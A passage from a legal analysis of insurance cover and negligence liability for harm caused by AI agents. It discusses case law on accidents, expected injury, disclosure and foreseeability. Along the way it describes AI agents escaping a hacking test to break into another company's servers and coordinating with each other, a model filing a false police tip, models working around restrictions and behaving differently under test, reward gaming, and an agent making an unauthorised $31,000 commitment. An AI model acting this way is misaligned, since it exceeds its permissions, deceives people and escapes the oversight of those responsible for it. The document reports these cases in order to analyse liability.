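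English law also takes the employer's point of view when deciding whether an injury was accidental. The UK Supreme Court's *Burnett or Grant v International Insurance Company of Hanover Ltd* (2021) concerned Craig Grant, who died outside a bar in Aberdeen after a door steward held him by the neck for up to three minutes. His widow claimed against the steward's employer, which had gone into liquidation, and then against its insurer. The policy, governed by English law, covered "accidental" injury. The judges followed *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), in which a man's permanent brain damage from a nightclub doorman's punch was accidental because the employer, as distinct from the doorman, had not intended it.

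The Court of Appeal said in *Hawley* that if the employer's board had adopted a deliberately aggressive policy towards troublesome customers, injuries that followed directly and foreseeably from the policy would very probably not have been accidental. This limit would matter to an AI developer.

Insurers can also change whose point of view counts by changing the contract. Grant's case depended on a clause that excluded liability from "deliberate acts" of the insured or of any employee. The UK Supreme Court interpreted this as deliberately causing injury, and the insurer lost because the steward had neither intended to injure Grant nor been reckless about it. In *KR and others v Royal and Sun Alliance Plc* (2006), a case about staff who abused children in residential homes, the insurer's older policies excluded deliberate acts of the insured. From 1981, as the High Court's judgment in *KR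 v Royal & Sun Alliance* records, the exclusion extended to partners, directors and managerial employees. The Court of Appeal held that the insurer did not have to pay for deliberate abuse that fell under the new wording. An insurer worried about AI agents could name them in such a clause.

### Why *Ledesma* did not help Meta

Meta relied on *Ledesma*, a 2018 case, when it blamed harmful posts by users. Judge Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court thought *Ledesma* supplied no "bright-line rule" for identifying an unforeseen happening. The judge described the making and viewing of posts as the "functional and intended result" of how Meta had allegedly built its platforms.

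The judge said little about why Hecht was different, but the difference seems to lie in what each business needed. Ledesma & Meyer needed an assistant superintendent to help run a building site, and the abuse of a pupil contributed nothing to that. Meta needed people to post things that others would keep looking at, and some of the posts that met that need were cruel or dangerous.

In these two cases, the courts appear to care more about whether the insured's plan relied on the kind of act that caused the harm than about how free the wrongdoer was from the insured's control. If cover depended on that freedom, Meta would have had a better case than Hecht's employer, because a teenager who posts bullying messages is a stranger to Meta, while Hecht's employer supervised him.

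### Is an AI agent more like an employee or a product?

A developer that wants its insurer to pay will compare its agent to Hecht, an employee who did something the company never asked for. The insurer will call the agent a product that did what the developer built it to do. No one has reported that either July incident led to bodily injury or physical damage, so testing the argument requires changing some facts.

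Suppose OpenAI's agents, while inside Hugging Face's systems, had switched off a cooling unit and started a fire. OpenAI could say that nobody told the agents to leave the test. Some of them refused to take part in the break-in, so it was hardly an inevitable result of how OpenAI had built them. The complaint about missing monitoring would also closely resemble the complaint that Ledesma & Meyer had failed to supervise Hecht.

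The insurer would answer that other people and experiences had shaped Hecht's character long before Ledesma & Meyer interviewed him. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its agents in a way that, by its own account, reinforced probing, and then gave them a hacking test with the safeguards relaxed. The test was meant to measure how well the agents could break into computers, whereas Hecht's job of managing a building site had nothing to do with abusing children.

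The insurer probably has the better argument about the agents that were still trying to pass the test. OpenAI's case is stronger for the agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access for the group, because their conduct no longer served anything OpenAI had assigned. Even then, the insurer could say that OpenAI had created the conditions in which the agents drifted from their tasks.

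The Philadelphia tip is a closer case. Suppose detectives had believed it and an officer had injured an innocent neighbour during an arrest. Filling in a form was plainly the kind of task Anthropic had asked its model to do, so an insurer could argue that the injury was no accident. But Anthropic had no use for an invented memory of a man near a murder scene, and testing whether the model could use web pages did not require lying to the police. A court might therefore find an accident if it looked at the false statement itself, but not if it described the assignment as "using web pages".

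The comparison with a product does not always favour the insurer. In *Geddes & Smith v. St. Paul Mercury Indemnity* (1959), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier of aluminium doors was covered when the doors failed unexpectedly after installation. The supplier had sold the doors deliberately but had not expected them to fail. In *Hogan v. Midland National* (1970), the same court considered a saw that cut timber to the wrong size. The maker's policy covered the timber that the saw had cut too narrow, but not the timber that the customer had deliberately cut too wide to allow for the fault.

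The robot developer could say that a robot that leaves its marked route has failed, just as the doors did. The insurer would reply that the doors stopped working, while the robot reached the shelf sooner than expected. By the insurer's reasoning, strangely, a robot that breaks down is easier to insure than one that works too well. The developer would have a good answer if its specification required the robot to keep to the route, because leaving the route would then be a failure by the developer's own standard.

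*Ledesma* is likely to be more useful to a deployer than to a developer. A warehouse company that leases the robot does not shape its objective, but chooses the robot, puts it to work and supervises it, much as an employer does with a new employee. If the company chose badly or supervised carelessly, the walkway injury could be an accident under its policy, even if the developer's insurer successfully argued that it was not an accident under the developer's. The electrician might then recover from the company's insurer but not from the developer's.

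### Facts that could decide the case

A court would probably first ask whether the step served the assigned goal. Hecht's abuse did nothing for the construction project, whereas the robot's short cut filled orders faster. How the goal is described matters, as it did in Meta's case, so a written instruction such as "fill orders quickly without entering walkways" could be valuable evidence for the developer.

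The developer's precautions would matter too. The Aberdeen steward had received training in acceptable methods of restraint and ignored it. A developer that had prohibited walkway crossings and found in testing that the robot followed the rule could give a similar account. If managers had removed the prohibition because it slowed the robot down, their decision would look more like the aggressive nightclub policy that the English judges had in mind.

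Frequency also matters, because a crossing that happens once in a million trips is easier to call unexpected than one that happens every afternoon. Whether any failure in supervision was an oversight or a decision matters too.

Most of this evidence would be in the developer's logs and internal messages, and the electrician's lawyer would usually have to write the complaint before seeing any of it. The lawyer would be wise to plead the failures of testing and supervision as separate wrongs, because the claim against Ledesma & Meyer took that form.

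### Can software intend anything in law?

Calling the robot's route a "choice" does not imply that the robot has intentions. Current law in the United States and England treats software as property, which cannot be sued or prosecuted. But many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and a company might try to avoid them by having software do the work.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a person should not be able to obtain a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. In their view, today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, and the law has two established ways to handle this. It can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, such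 as reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as their example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot that invents a list of crimes has no knowledge in this sense, so a literal reading of the rule could leave nobody liable. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering output and testing the model. They see little harm in dropping the inquiry into malice, since American law requires proof of a speaker's state of mind largely so that fear of being sued doesn't stop people from saying valuable things, and software has no such fear.

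Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, focus more on the system's behaviour. After something has gone wrong, they would have a court use three features of the system as proxies for what the law normally looks for in a person. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then map how people, companies and AI systems had affected one another, and divide the blame among the people and companies.

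Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. The court is supposed to use evidence about what the agents were pursuing, and about the safeguards they lacked, to trace the copying back to a human decision. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and reject legal personhood for AI.

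*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes a related proposal, a set of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. It also leaves personhood aside. As the law firm Jones Walker explains in a summary, the paper separates who counts as a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility.

One objection to all such proposals is that they credit software with something that belongs to people. Ayres and Balkin would sometimes presume an intention in the program, but even they insist that human beings are "always the real parties in interest". In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has long recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but that they have acted through human officeholders whom a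 court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Rajagopalan is arguing against personhood, but the same worry applies to intent, because a court that finds the software meant to do harm has nobody to question.

A more practical problem is that a system's behaviour can be poor evidence of what its designers intended. The boat-racing agent persistently pursued the targets in its lagoon, so a court using Mukherjee and Chang's first test would find strong evidence of a goal. That behaviour was good evidence of what the training had produced, but Clark and Amodei had wanted the agent to win the race. The behaviour would be more useful in deciding negligence, because it helps show what a careful designer should have noticed.

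### Why the system's intent is not the insured's

Even if a court accepted that OpenAI's agents intended to break into Hugging Face, OpenAI's insurer would still have to connect that intent to OpenAI. The standard US policy excludes injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", and software is not an insured. The California Supreme Court did not attribute Hecht's allegedly malicious intentions to his employer, and it would be odd to treat a developer more harshly than that employer because the intent belonged to a machine instead of a person.

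An insurer might try to borrow Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Negligence is usually a failure to guard against foreseeable harm, so treating foreseeable harm as intended, and attributing that intention to the insured, would remove cover for most negligence involving AI. Ayres and Balkin designed the presumption to stop companies from avoiding liability. Denying cover would be a poor use of it, because that could leave the injured person with an unpaid judgment.

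Attributing more intent to the system might even help the insured, because an agent with purposes of its own looks more like Hecht and less like a door or a saw. So the developer has reason to tell its insurer that the agent acted on its own initiative, and the insurer has reason to call it a tool.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars the developer from using this argument as a defence to the injured person's claim, but apparently not against its own insurer. Even then, a company might hesitate to argue in court that its product makes its own choices while assuring customers that the product is under control.

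What the agents wrote could still hurt OpenAI's claim for cover if people at the company had read it in time. An engineer who saw a plan to attack another firm's servers and let the run continue would have personally expected the attack. So the internal team that noticed agents exchanging messages in late May matters more to the insurance question than any agent's stated purpose. An insurer would want to know what the team members expected to happen next and whom they told.

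## Do a developer's own warnings make the harm expected?

AI developers publish a lot of material that an insurer could use against them. OpenAI has explained that its training reinforced attempts to probe a test environment, and Anthropic has described models that worked around restrictions instead of stopping. If a later model from either company injures someone through similar behavior, the insurer can cite the company's own report to argue that the company expected the injury.

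In California, that argument should usually fail under the exclusion for expected injury, because a company can know that its system may hurt someone without knowing that injury is almost certain. The report is more dangerous to the developer earlier, when the court decides whether there was an accident at all.

### Degrees of knowledge

Suppose nobody at the warehouse robot's developer thought about walkways, although a careful engineer would have. The collision was then a foreseeable risk, which may be enough for a negligence claim. If the engineers had seen the robot cut across an empty walkway in testing and sold it anyway, the collision would have been a known risk. If they had seen it drive through crowds every few minutes, they would have known a collision was practically certain, even if they hoped to avoid one. The injury would be intended only if they wanted it.

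The expected-or-intended exclusion removes cover for injury that was intended and, in California, for injury that was practically certain. Older policies put this limit in the definition of an occurrence. For example, the chemical manufacturer's policies in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1993 California Supreme Court case, covered only damage that the insured had neither expected nor intended. The placement can matter in a close case, because the insured normally has to prove an occurrence, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

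Under the known-loss rule, a company cannot insure itself against a loss that has already happened or is certain to happen, so OpenAI could not have bought cover in August for the July break-in. But in a 1995 decision in the Montrose litigation, the California Supreme Court held that a company can still buy insurance while its liability remains uncertain, even if a government agency has warned that it may have to pay. A published test result usually reveals a danger, not an actual injury, so the rule should rarely prevent a developer from being covered.

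### What Armstrong knew about asbestos

In *Armstrong World Industries, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1996), a California Court of Appeal case, the insured company, Armstrong, made asbestos products and installed insulation. By the early 1960s, some of its executives knew that breathing asbestos dust could be dangerous. Its insurance manager was "alarmed" by the number of workers claiming compensation and expected more claims. An insurer argued that Armstrong had therefore expected people to fall ill.

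The court disagreed, holding that an insured "expects" an injury only if it actually knows or believes that the injury is practically certain. Armstrong's managers thought workers would be safe as long as the company controlled the dust, and the insurance manager blamed the rising claims on the workers' jobs at other firms. The evidence might have shown that Armstrong should have expected the injuries, but the insurer had to prove that Armstrong did expect them. The judges reasoned that liability insurance would be pointless if it excluded all damage that a prudent person would have foreseen.

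Section 533 of the California Insurance Code, which bars insurance for a person's own wilful acts, applies to about the same conduct as the exclusion. It does not apply to negligence, and the parties cannot contract out of it. The California Court of Appeal noted in Armstrong's case that *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993) had applied the section to deliberate wrongdoing that the insured expected to cause harm, even if harm was not its purpose.

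Courts in some other states ask what a reasonable company would have expected. Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (2025), an article about chatbot users who lose touch with reality, suggests that a product's training and guardrails could be important evidence in those states. A developer's published warning would also be important evidence, since it's hard to call an injury unexpected when the developer had described how it might happen.

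Like Armstrong, a developer that reports occasional misbehaviour has general knowledge of a danger. But Armstrong's managers believed their precautions worked. A developer that tested its model with the precautions switched on and still recorded violations could not claim that belief, so its only remaining argument would be that it had not expected a violation to injure anyone.

### What a builder knew about a damp floor

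The builder in *Navigators Specialty Insurance Company v. Moorefield Construction, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2016) had more specific knowledge. Moorefield was building a Best Buy store. The specification allowed the concrete floor to give off no more than five pounds of moisture per 1,000 square feet, but two rounds of tests in the summer of 2003 gave readings between 6.6 and 9.5 pounds. The concrete needed another four to eight months to dry. The store's backers wanted it open for the holidays, and the contract penalised delay, so they approved laying the floor tiles and Moorefield had it done.

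Moorefield thought it was safe to lay the floor. Its president testified that 49 of about 50 earlier floors had also exceeded their limits and that none had failed. The tiles were coming loose by the store's grand opening, and the repairs eventually cost $377,404. The California Court of Appeal held that this was not an accident, despite Moorefield's sincere mistake, because the company had deliberately laid the floor knowing the test results. The tree cases treated sincere mistakes the same way.

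The two decisions are hard to reconcile in practice, even though they interpret different words. In Armstrong's case the judges asked whether the company had "expected" the injuries. In Moorefield's they asked whether there had been an "accident", for which the insured's intentions are supposed to be irrelevant. Moorefield did not believe that damage was practically certain, so under the test in Armstrong's case it probably would not have "expected" the damage. If a known risk is enough to rule out an accident, an insurer will seldom need the exclusion, and the high standard of knowledge set in Armstrong's case will protect few companies.

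Meta relied on the asbestos decision, but Judge Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court instead drew on Moorefield's case and described the damaged floor there as the result of "a known risk". The judge found no accident, so did not need to consider the insurers' other arguments.

In the decision about the floor, the judges declined to say that every construction defect falls outside a liability policy, and they distinguished the case of a contractor who learns only later that the work was defective. So an AI developer's position may depend on what its tests found and what it did next. Suppose its own rules forbid releasing a model that breaks restrictions in more than one test run per thousand. If the tests find eight per thousand and managers release the model anyway to meet a launch date, that would look very much like Moorefield's decision. A developer whose results fell within its limit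 would have a stronger case for comparing itself to Armstrong.

A developer that sets itself a strict written limit also gives its insurer a standard to measure it against. A record of millions of harmless tasks may not help the developer much, since 49 sound floors did not help Moorefield.

### When a developer can predict 200 harmful acts

A very small risk per task becomes a near certainty of harm when a system is used often enough. If an agent commits one harmful act in every ten million tasks, and customers give it two billion tasks a year, the expected number of harmful acts is 200 a year. A single customer who gives it a thousand tasks a year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering one that year.

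If each task is independent of the others, the number of harmful acts per year will fall between about 170 and 230 in 19 years out of 20, and the chance of a year with none is roughly 1 in 10^87. The developer can therefore be practically certain that its system will harm somebody, without knowing whom or when.

An insurer could argue that the developer expects these injuries. The asbestos decision offers some support for this argument. In it, the California Court of Appeal quoted an insurance treatise by Keeton and Widiss, which says that insurance does not ordinarily pay for losses so regular that people regard them as a cost of the activity. Two hundred injuries a year might look like a running cost that the developer should include in its prices.

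The same problem arises in American tort law. Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, says that a person intends a result if they act with the purpose of causing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Read literally, this would make every car manufacturer an intentional wrongdoer, since it knows that some of its cars will kill people. Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, explains that a comment in the 2005 draft avoided this by limiting substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows it will harm "a particular victim", or someone in a small class of potential victims "within a localized area". Simons thinks this wording is imperfect but a good start.

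This definition would exclude two hundred unknown victims scattered among millions of customers, but it might cover the people in a single warehouse. If the robot hits someone once in every million trips, and the robots in one building make three million trips a year, the developer should expect three collisions a year among the few dozen people who work there, with about a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

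The comment concerns intentional torts, and a court interpreting an insurance policy does not have to follow it. Simons himself discusses whether torts and the insurance exclusion could have separate standards. Still, a court would have good reason to adopt a similar limit. Helmreich and Pritchard use the term "aggregative agents" for organisations such as airlines and hospitals, which can hardly operate without injuring someone on rare occasions. If statistical certainty of injury were enough to exclude cover, these organisations would lose their insurance once they were large enough to predict that accidents would happen, even though insurers rely on that predictability to set premiums.

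A developer can publish an expected number of harmful acts without being practically certain that any will occur. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that this year's model contains a hidden flaw, and the flaw would cause 2,000 harmful acts. The expected number is 200, but nine times out of ten the model harms nobody. Harm from AI may well follow this pattern, because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

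### What a laboratory rate shows

A developer is unlikely to have a reliable figure as small as one in ten million. Many published rates come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Suppose that in three of every hundred test runs, a model used a password it had not been given. Multiplying that rate by two billion tasks would predict 60 million incidents a year, which is far too high because most ordinary tasks do not put someone else's password within reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also working on hacking problems with their safeguards relaxed. Such rates also count improper acts rather than injuries, and many improper acts, like the false tip in Philadelphia, hurt no one.

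A low failure rate in tests can also make harm seem less likely than it is. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Over two billion comparable tasks, that rate would mean about six million failures. To show that the rate was no higher than one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million test runs without a failure. The model might also behave better when it recognises a test, and customers will put it to uses that nobody tested.

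A laboratory rate is therefore good evidence that the developer knew about a type of behaviour, but weak evidence that it knew an injury was practically certain. Customer complaints would usually be stronger evidence for an insurer. If the robot had already hit three people in one warehouse and the developer left it running, the insurer could cite *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979). There the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that damage was not accidental when the insured took a calculated risk that it would occur.

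### Does the law punish disclosure?

If a developer can lose insurance cover because it knew about a risk, it might prefer not to test for it. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the companies best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. The insurance cases lend this some support. In *Chu v. Canadian Indemnity* (1990), California's Court of Appeal said that sellers of defective condominiums would lose cover for damage from defects they had known about before the sale, but not for damage from defects they had carelessly failed to discover. The judges in Armstrong's case adopted the same reasoning.

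However, knowing about a bad test result endangers cover even if the developer keeps the result private. Moorefield never published its moisture readings, but its opponents found them in other companies' files. Moorefield's credibility suffered because its own file of more than 4,000 pages did not contain them. The flooring firm's president testified that Moorefield had telephoned to ask the firm to "lose the folder". An AI developer would probably find it even harder to keep a bad result secret, because it has logs, outside testers and departing employees.

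A developer that publishes its warnings can still lose its insurer-funded legal defence sooner. Navigators paid for Moorefield's lawyers and contributed $1 million to a settlement while disputing cover. The California Court of Appeal held that Navigators had owed a defence at that point because cover was still possible, but that it could recover the part of its payment that went towards damages. If the readings had been on a public website from the start, the claimants could have cited them in their complaint, and Navigators might have refused to pay for any lawyers, as Meta's insurers did for most of the claims against Meta. However, a clear public warning may help a developer defend against a claim that it failed to warn users of a danger.

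An AI developer that skipped testing could lose a negligence case for that reason. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law held that an asbestos manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert and must test its products. The risk of liability only partly answers Rane's argument, because the careless developer's insurer might have to pay. If managers had cancelled the tests in order to stay ignorant, however, a California court might well find no accident, because the decision was deliberate.

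Insurers have a reason to want testing. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how companies can adopt better safety practices to get lower premiums. That incentive depends on insurers being willing to sell cover.

Some developers can no longer lawfully stay silent about everything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents to regulators. But SB 53 mainly covers disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would not require the robot's developer to publish the robot's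 collision rate. Neither law protects the insurance coverage of a company that complies.

Developers also have duties to their insurers. In California, a business applying for insurance must disclose material facts that it knows and the insurer has no means of discovering. If the business conceals them, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start. English law is stricter. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose material facts that it knows or ought to know, including any that a reasonable search of the information available to it would reveal. A developer could not avoid this duty by leaving its test logs unread, although the Act does not require it to run new tests.

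A developer that tells its insurer about bad test results may lose coverage for the danger they reveal. The trial judge in Moorefield's case thought Navigators would probably have excluded the floor if it had known about the readings. Disclosure can also help the developer. The California Court of Appeal, explaining why Armstrong had not expected the injuries, mentioned that engineers sent by Armstrong's insurers had inspected its sites and raised no concerns about asbestos. A developer that gives its insurer the test results and still receives a policy without a special exclusion has some evidence that both sides thought the remaining danger was insurable.

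Rane wants regulators to require both testing and disclosure. Courts would presume that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people, and a developer could rebut the presumption with published results and independent tests. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers terms more generous to developers, who would receive immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. That would reward openness, but the electrician with the broken leg would have nobody to sue. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which could pay people like the electrician.

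A simpler solution would be a policy clause stating that a published test result does not, by itself, show that the insured expected an injury or prevent the injury from counting as an accident. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that policies written expressly for AI losses will develop much as cyber insurance did. Insurers could add this clause to those policies and ask to see the test results before setting the premium.

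## Is the harm foreseeable when the exact behaviour is not?

A policy clause about published test results would settle matters only between a developer and its insurer. The electrician with the broken leg still has to win in negligence, and the robot's developer is likely to argue that nobody could have predicted the short cut across the walkway. In England and most of the United States, that defence usually fails if a careful developer would have foreseen the general kind of harm. But lawyers can make almost any event look unpredictable by describing it in enough detail, or predictable by describing it vaguely.

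### Duty, breach and remoteness

Foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence claim. The first is whether the defendant had a duty to take care for the safety of people like the claimant. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody would have foreseen danger to a person in her position. English judges rarely argue about duty when one person's act physically injures another, but they often do when the loss is financial.

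The claimant must also prove breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken against the foreseeable risks. The exact injury matters little to breach. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) studies how American negligence law should treat autonomous agents, and it borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they took the same risk.

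Even a careless defendant does not have to pay for every consequence. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and English lawyers call it remoteness.

### Burning oil and an exploding lamp

The leading English authority on remoteness is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian case that the Privy Council in London heard on appeal. A ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. Molten metal set light to floating waste and then to the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, as it did, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for the fire, which was a different kind of damage.

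In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that English courts also follow, Post Office workers went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went exploring, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, even though the explosion was not.

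The kind of harm therefore has to be foreseeable, but the precise route to it usually does not. Judges do not always agree on what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid slid into a vat of very hot molten chemical. The employer could have foreseen a splash. Instead, the heat changed the lid chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different from a splash and rejected the worker's claim, a decision that is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

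The House of Lords took a broader view in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotting boat beside a block of flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen a child falling through the rotten planks, but not this accident. The Lords held that the council should have foreseen children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. Lord Hoffmann warned against underestimating children's ingenuity in finding unexpected ways to do mischief. The electrician's lawyer could similarly warn against underestimating the ability of a robot that learned by trial and error to find unexpected ways to cause harm.

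Whether a harm is foreseeable can depend as much on the evidence as on how the harm is described. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), the owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought their own claim. On different evidence, the Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire, which would have cost nothing to avoid. In the earlier case, the wharf's operator had good reason not to press the argument that fire was foreseeable, because its own welders had started the fire and, at that time, carelessness on its part would have defeated its claim completely.

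A warehouse company that sues over damage done by a robot would face a milder version of this problem. If the company argues that anyone could have predicted the robot's short cut, the developer will ask why the company did nothing about it. The problem is milder because a claimant's own fault now usually just reduces the damages.

Courts also judge foreseeability by what people knew at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two hospital patients paralysed in 1947 by anaesthetic contaminated with disinfectant, which had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody knew of the danger in 1947, although a hospital that did the same a few years later would have been careless. An AI developer may likewise be able to argue that a type of harm was unforeseeable only the first time it happens. After July 2026, a developer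 that tests its agents' hacking ability cannot plausibly say that a break-in at another company was unimaginable.

### The Hugging Face break-in at three levels of detail

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI's lawyers would want to describe the break-in step by step. Agents recovered the hidden answer to a hacking test, read online that the grader would check how they had found it, exchanged messages, and kept breaking into Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader did not make. Nobody could have foreseen that sequence, so the claim would fail if Hugging Face had to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

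Described in less detail, a model being tested for hacking ability, with its safeguards relaxed, left the test and attacked another company's computers to improve its result. A court would probably find this foreseeable, because the test measured hacking and an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The outcome is uncertain, however, because OpenAI could reply that reaching the internet is very different from taking over another company's server.

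Hugging Face's lawyers might prefer to describe the harm as an agent with network access interfering with someone else's computers, which was clearly foreseeable. But that description would also cover a shopping agent that overloads a ticket website, and it would help a court little in deciding what OpenAI should have done differently.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts offers a sensible way to choose among these descriptions. It limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless, so a court would start with the precaution the defendant failed to take. If the defendant carelessly failed to monitor the tests, the court would ask why they needed monitoring, and one obvious reason is to catch a hacking agent that has left its test. The description of a model leaving the test and attacking another company therefore seems the best of the three, because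 it includes the facts that made monitoring worthwhile.

A court must also describe the damage. Hugging Face's losses were mainly financial, so a court might refuse to award damages however foreseeable the losses were. If the agents had switched off a cooling unit and caused a fire that burned a technician, OpenAI could cite *The Wagon Mound* and argue that it could have foreseen stolen data but not a fire. This argument would be fairly strong if the agents could normally reach only office computers, but much weaker if OpenAI knew they might reach machinery.

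### Can a developer rely on its system's unpredictability?

Abungu expects developers to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. In one of the article's examples, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer would say that the error emerged from how the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. California bans blaming an AI system's autonomy but still allows evidence about foreseeability, so a developer could still make this argument there.

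Abungu replies that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Computer scientists call this abstraction. AI developers similarly specify an objective and leave the method to training. They could use simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but they prefer opaque ones because these perform better. In Abungu's view, a developer that accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

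Abungu's proposed reform is narrower than this argument might suggest, because it concerns only the duty of care in cases of personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents. When deciding whether a duty exists, Oregon's courts already presume, in effect, that harm is foreseeable, so the reform would change nothing there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons, which Abungu would limit to extraordinary matters such as national security.

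New York judges look closely at the facts of each case to decide whether there was a duty, so the heart patient's family might lose before a jury heard the evidence. Abungu wants such courts to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether there was a duty. Kentucky's courts made a similar change to negligence law in general because judges had been dismissing too many claims early.

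Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause as they are, arguing that juries decide them on the facts and treat both sides fairly. This is the weakest part of the proposal. The developer's main argument is that the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, and Abungu acknowledges that a claim can fail at proximate cause for that reason. The heart patient's family could win on duty before the judge and then lose to the same argument before the jury.

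Some cases Abungu cites suggest that the danger is modest. In one, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. Both courts found the harm foreseeable. Abungu also reports that another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause, which would address the developer's argument more directly.

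The argument about choice also has a problem. A decision tree cannot do the work of a modern agent, and Abungu accepts that the risks of opaque design are inseparable from its benefits, so choosing an opaque design is much the same as choosing to build an agent. That choice is a poor reason to call developers careless, though it may well justify making them pay for the harm their agents do.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises scholars who assume that AI is too disruptive for ordinary tort law. According to Abungu's summary, the article argues that a developer can be liable if it should have foreseen the category of harm, and that the law needs refinement more than an overhaul. *Hughes* suggests that English courts could reach the same result without reform.

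### Dividing fault between user and developer

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that describing harm broadly can help establish a duty, but points out that it does not divide the fault between the user and the developer, because both could have foreseen that an agent might misbehave. Yao proposes that courts look at how the person and the agent were working together when the harmful step occurred.

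In one of Yao's examples, taken from a newspaper report, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao classes this as collaboration, because the man set the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao calls it pure tool use when a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and autonomous drift when the agent replaces the person's goal with another.

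To classify a harmful step, a court would check the agent's log for four things:

- whether a person had set an overall goal
- whether a chain of subgoals or actions connected that goal to the step
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions
- whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that could not be undone or that affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation.

The Davos sponsorship was connected to the man's goal, although he had not authorised it. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. The firm that supplied the agent might be liable for letting it make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. In a case of drift, Yao compares the agent to an employee who leaves work on a "frolic" of their own. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be liable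 for a defective design.

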